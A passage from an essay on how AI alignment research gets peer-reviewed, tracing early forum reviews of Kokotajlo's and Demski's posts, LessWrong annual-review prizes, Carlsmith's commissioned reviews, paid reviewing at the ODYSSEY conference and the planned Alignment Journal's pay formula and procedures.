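Demski had been willing to argue about the agenda when it first appeared. John Wentworth suggested in the comments that a machine should treat what people tell it as an attempt to communicate, and work out what they meant from their choice of message. Demski admitted that this was "utterly missing from my model as written", but objected that starting from that assumption would lock the machine into one theory of communication. Wentworth largely agreed.

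Demski later collected ten of his posts in a sequence, *Pointing at Normativity*. Six predate the review, and the other four appeared from about 2023 on. No change in his work can be traced to the review. He had published *Recursive Quantilizers II*, a separate post about the technical design, on 2 December 2020, six months before Perret recommended a split. In it he listed reinterpretable feedback and feedback on the whole process as requirements that his first version had failed to meet. The original agenda kept both its language example and its quantilizer section.

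Perret's complaints were mostly about exposition, scope and motivation, whereas the first review had depended on a premise that Kokotajlo said he didn't hold. Kokotajlo had an obvious reason to reply, since readers might misunderstand his argument. An author told that an example is distracting, or that a section belongs in another post, can agree or disagree without replying publicly. Perret's requests for clearer terms and a stronger justification were also close to the pressure that Collman had worried about, though Perret didn't treat the gaps as a reason to give up on the agenda.

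However, Shimi was too pessimistic in suspecting that only the underlying research can be reviewed. A commenter on the original post had doubted that people could give good feedback at arbitrarily high levels, because when they think abstractly they often miss considerations that would be obvious in a concrete case. The commenter also thought Demski's requirements were stronger than necessary, since a machine with a decent grasp of what it means to be helpful might be safe enough. Both objections bear on whether the research is worth doing, and a reviewer could have raised them before there were any results.

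## Getting reviews rewarded and built into a forum

The review of "Learning Normativity" was the last one the three published. The series page holds the call for posts and the two reviews, and its description is still in the present tense. There is no sign of the guidelines Shimi hoped to write or of a public explanation for why the reviews stopped. Shimi later ran Refine, an incubator for alignment researchers at the company Conjecture, and wrote a retrospective on it, *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022), but he is not known to have written one about the reviews.

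### The review on the ballot

The first review came up again in the LessWrong annual review, in which users nominate posts from an earlier year, review them and vote. Raymond Arnold organised the round for 2021 posts, which finished in early 2023. He explained in *The 2021 Review Phase* that a nominated post needed at least one review to reach the final vote. He most wanted reviews containing something new to readers, such as a fact or a rebuttal of a key argument. He also asked for specific examples of how a post had helped someone, and for advice on improving it.

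The Kokotajlo review was itself a 2021 post, so it was eligible for the annual review. It received only one review there, a single sentence that begins, "Man, I haven't had time to thoroughly review this". The writer thought it would be sad to leave out an in-depth review of another post in the running. This was enough to put it on the ballot. Perret's review of "Learning Normativity" did not reach the ballot.

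According to *Voting Results for the 2021 Review*, users nominated 452 posts, 149 of them received a review, and 238 people voted. Kokotajlo's post came eighth. The review of it came 144th, with only five posts below it. (The published list starts at zero, so it shows them at 7 and 143.)

This result is weak evidence of whether the review was useful. Voters marked posts as good or important, which puts a critique at a disadvantage because people who haven't read the original get little out of it. A low total may also mean that few people voted on a post. Kokotajlo, whom the review was supposed to help, was at most one voter among 238. The "Master Argument" document he wrote after talking to Shimi was probably the most useful thing to come out of the exchange, but it wasn't on the ballot.

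Voters didn't object to reviews as such. Nate Soares's comments on a report by Joseph Carlsmith finished 35th.

### What a review was worth

Arnold believed that serious reviews were a lot of work for very little reward, so he set up prizes. *Highlights and Prizes from the 2021 Review Phase* (2023) lists his rates. A review that gave some specific reasons for liking or disliking a post earned $50. A good-faith attempt to evaluate the post, or significant new information about it, earned $100, and he paid more at his discretion. By 23 January 2023 he had awarded $4,425, with no single prize above $200.

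He offered $300 to $1,000 for a very comprehensive review of a top post, and invited anyone unsure about the payoff to message him first. But by his account, nobody had written a particularly in-depth review during that phase.

The prizes mostly went to comments, some of which people would presumably have written for nothing. One winner objected that they hadn't written any reviews, and was told that some remarks on their own post had counted. Another commenter, a student without a job, called $100 for a couple of hours' work "a pretty big deal". It would matter less to an established researcher. Shimi's $60,000 grant from the Long-Term Future Fund comes to about $30 an hour over a 2,000-hour year, so $100 would buy a little over three hours of his time, which is enough to write a thoughtful comment but hardly enough to check an argument and its references.

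Arnold's higher offer was more realistic, since at the same hourly rate $1,000 would pay three reviewers for about eleven hours each. He was leaning towards a retroactive prize of $400 to $1,000 for the review of Kokotajlo's post, and he credited Shimi, Collman and Perret with starting a process for peer review in general. Kokotajlo said he endorsed rewarding them, although he had complained that they misread him.

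There is no public record that Arnold paid it. His list does give Shimi $175, but for two shorter reviews that Shimi wrote during the annual review. One was of Eliezer Yudkowsky's attack on biological forecasts of AI timelines, and the other was of a post by Andrew Critch about AI catastrophes that no single agent causes. The final announcement, *Prizes for the 2021 Review*, names none of the three reviewers, but it covers prizes for posts, so their absence doesn't show whether Arnold paid.

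Most of the money went to posts, whose prizes add up to about $16,000, nearly four times what Arnold had awarded for reviews by late January. Kokotajlo got $600 for "Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute" alone. Arnold would have liked the post prizes to be much larger too, and mentioned the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major donor to work on AI risk.

Even a generous retroactive prize has a weakness as an incentive, because a reviewer in March 2021 could not have known that anyone would consider paying for the work in January 2023. The prize might encourage later reviewers if they expect the same treatment, but then it matters whether the first reviewer actually got the money.

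The pattern continued in the following year's round, when the first ten review prizes again ranged from $50 to $200 and six went to authors reviewing their own posts. An author looking back after a year can explain a lot about what went wrong, but a self-review isn't peer review.

### Asking people directly

Carlsmith's report on whether power-seeking AI systems could cause an existential catastrophe had a different kind of review. Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, split the argument into premises and put a probability on each. Open Philanthropy asked a range of people to review his draft, including academic philosophers, Soares and Kokotajlo. Carlsmith then published reviews with his responses, and a table of the reviewers' own probabilities. Their overall estimates of the risk ranged from far below 1% to well over 50%.

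Asking reviewers to give a probability for each premise is useful because it shows readers where two people disagree and makes the reviewer work out which premises the author is relying on. If Shimi, Collman and Perret had tried this with Kokotajlo's post, they might have noticed that "developers will soon have a trillion times more compute" wasn't one of its premises. It would have worked less well for "Learning Normativity", which has no chain of premises leading to a forecast.

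The larger difference is that Open Philanthropy, an organisation with money and contacts, requested the reviews. Most people who post on a forum have no such organisation to find a dozen readers for them.

### Would reviewers catch anything?

LessWrong's team wanted more reviewing of alignment work but hesitated to build anything official. During the same annual review, Oliver Habryka published a post asking for reviews of alignment work. He wrote that many people had told him they wished the field had more of a review process, but he worried that the field was too young to agree on standards, and he lacked the time to maintain something good. So he proposed using the annual review as a test bed. Users had nominated 88 alignment posts from 2021, and he asked the people who wanted better reviewing to start with those.

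Two of the people he said had raised the subject had doubts. Rohin Shah had often complained that alignment work was conceptually confused or asserted things without arguing for them. But he wrote that reviewers could fix this only if they were more competent than the authors, which he didn't expect. He also predicted that they would go over "the same old cruxes and disagreements" about whether the work was worth doing, whereas he usually found attention to the details useful. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an alignment research group, agreed with Shah about a forum review.

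Another commenter pointed out that a reviewer only needs to be prone to different mistakes than the author, not better than the author. Shah accepted that he had overstated his point but kept his prediction.

The two 2021 reviews partly support his view and partly count against it. Collman's coin game was the sort of detail Shah wanted, and Kokotajlo hadn't addressed it in his post. But it came up in the comments, after the review itself had got the main premise wrong.

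Shah's account of his own habits is probably better evidence about the shortage of reviews than his prediction is. He already gave authors private feedback on their papers. Making it public would take perhaps ten times more work, because he would have to write for people with very different backgrounds and would hold himself to a higher standard. He thought public reviews would help readers, who can judge evidence far more easily once somebody has checked the details and pointed out where it is stronger or weaker than it looks. But the reviewer would have to do the extra work, and Shah wasn't sure it was worth the time.

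A member of the LessWrong team suggested that detailed checking might be more useful soon after publication, and that judgements about how a post fits into the field might be better made two years later. If so, the annual review comes too late for what Shimi, Collman and Perret had attempted. By the time Arnold awarded prizes, Kokotajlo had been correcting the same misreading for almost two years.

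One commenter had been thinking about a properly funded alignment journal that would pay for high-effort reviews, reject unsuitable papers within a week and finish a first review within two weeks. They said that four months counted as good at existing venues, where reviewers often knew little about alignment and complained about side issues. They also doubted the popular view that researchers already get enough feedback from colleagues. They thought authors ask for too little criticism from people who think differently, because it is uncomfortable to receive and tiring to use. Such criticism is also tiring to give, they said. Someone else objected that a new journal would split people's attention, and would have preferred to pay for reviews on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum.

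### Paying reviewers in advance

The organisers of ILIAD, a series of alignment conferences, tried paid reviewing on a small scale for the proceedings of their 2025 conference, ODYSSEY. They offered $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one. For each accepted paper, one reviewer could earn another $100 by writing a "reviewer abstract", a short public account of the paper's contents, strengths and weaknesses. Papers averaged two and a half reviews at about $300 each, which brought the total to roughly $850 a paper, including the abstract.

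*An Alignment Journal* reports encouraging but limited results. The first reviews arrived promptly, but replies after the conference were slow. Authors and reviewers fought over the abstracts much less than the organisers had expected. The organisers hadn't yet sent out the payments or asked participants what they thought of them. It is hard to tell what effect the money had, because there was no unpaid group for comparison and the conference deadline alone may explain the prompt reviews.

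One of the papers, by Abram Demski, was about when an agent that follows a particular decision theory would choose to keep following it. In a signed reviewer abstract, the philosopher Daniel Herrmann explained what Demski had proved and why it might matter. He also warned that the formalism was dense, that the theorems relied on strong assumptions, and that readers hoping for surprising mathematics might find the proofs anticlimactic. Readers can use the abstract to decide whether to read the paper. Perret's review of Demski's agenda was much longer and aimed at several audiences.

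The Alignment Journal, a sister project of ILIAD, plans to do the same thing permanently and pay more. Its founders expect to spend about $3,000 a paper on reviewers. They suggested this starting formula for one review:

- a base of $100 plus $20 a page, doubled if the review is excellent
- $100 for each week before a four-week deadline
- $300 for writing the reviewer abstract.

An ordinary review of a 20-page paper, delivered in three weeks, would earn $600, and an excellent one delivered in two weeks, with the abstract, would earn $1,500. The founders recognise that reviewers may resent an editor's opinion of their work, that editors may favour friends, and that some people, such as most government employees, can't accept the money. They are prepared to change the scheme or drop it.

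The procedures compare like this:

| | Who chooses the work | Who pays | Can the author reply before publication? | What readers see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong annual review | Users nominate posts, and reviewers pick among them | The LessWrong team, through prizes afterwards | No, only in the comments | Signed or pseudonymous reviews under the post, and the vote |
| ODYSSEY proceedings | Authors submit, and editors accept or reject | The organisers, at set rates | Yes | The paper and a reviewer abstract |
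| Alignment Journal (planned) | Authors submit, at first by invitation, and editors decide | The journal, from donations | Yes | The paper and a reviewer abstract, with reviewers named by default |

The author's reply matters most for a case like Kokotajlo's. The journal's founders want to let reviewers ask questions before writing a full report, so that nobody writes a long one based on a misconception. Authors can ask for changes to the reviewer abstract, and can withdraw the paper if they can't agree on the wording with the reviewers and editors. Under this process, Kokotajlo would have had a chance to say "I don't even believe it!" before anyone else read the review.

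Readers lose out when a paper fails, because the journal publishes no reviewer abstract and a popular argument with a serious flaw can keep circulating with no criticism attached. The tentative rules do let reviewers post their own comments elsewhere. Kokotajlo's suggestion of starting with the highest-karma posts doesn't really fit a system where authors decide whether to submit.

The journal also intends to borrow an idea from forums by listing the papers under review on its website and letting researchers volunteer to review them, on the theory that interest strongly motivates people to read closely. Reviewers may use language models, and the journal may supply an AI-written report, though probably only after the human reviewers have posted theirs, so that it doesn't anchor them.

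When the Alignment Journal announced its eight senior editors in 2026, it was only starting to invite papers and planned to open submissions to everyone in October. Its procedures could therefore be compared with the 2021 reviews, but it had no results yet. Its first-year funding came mainly from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors. Jess Riedel, one of the journal's two managing editors, has in effect answered Shah by saying that an imperfect review of a worthwhile manuscript is better than none, and that a reviewer abstract lets reviewers tell readers how unsure they are.

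### Work the journal may not take

Neither of the 2021 posts would easily fit the Alignment Journal. The journal normally requires a preprint on a standard academic server, so a forum post alone would not be enough. A submission's claims should also still matter if any particular model were deleted, whereas Kokotajlo based his scenarios on enlarged versions of GPT-3 and AlphaStar. Editors will reject agendas that lack "a strong technical or conceptual contribution" without sending them to reviewers. Demski's might have met that standard, since he at least sketched a design, but many research agendas on the forum would not.

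The annual review remains the main organised option for these. The Alignment Forum's *Reviews (All Years)* page gathers its reviews, which makes them easier to find than ordinary comments.

The Unjournal, an organisation that commissions public evaluations of research, may come closer to what Shimi, Collman and Perret had in mind. In April 2026 its team was considering a faster, lighter track for AI governance, and whether to take on more technical safety research without duplicating the Alignment Journal, according to The Unjournal's *Team Discussion* (2026). The team was also deciding whether to go ahead with an evaluation of "How Well Does RL Scale?", a 2025 post by the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord had read slopes off charts whose numbers had been removed, and inferred that one way of improving AI models was near its effective limit. Like Kokotajlo's post, it was an online essay about how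 far extra compute would take AI, and it depended on a chain of checkable quantitative steps.
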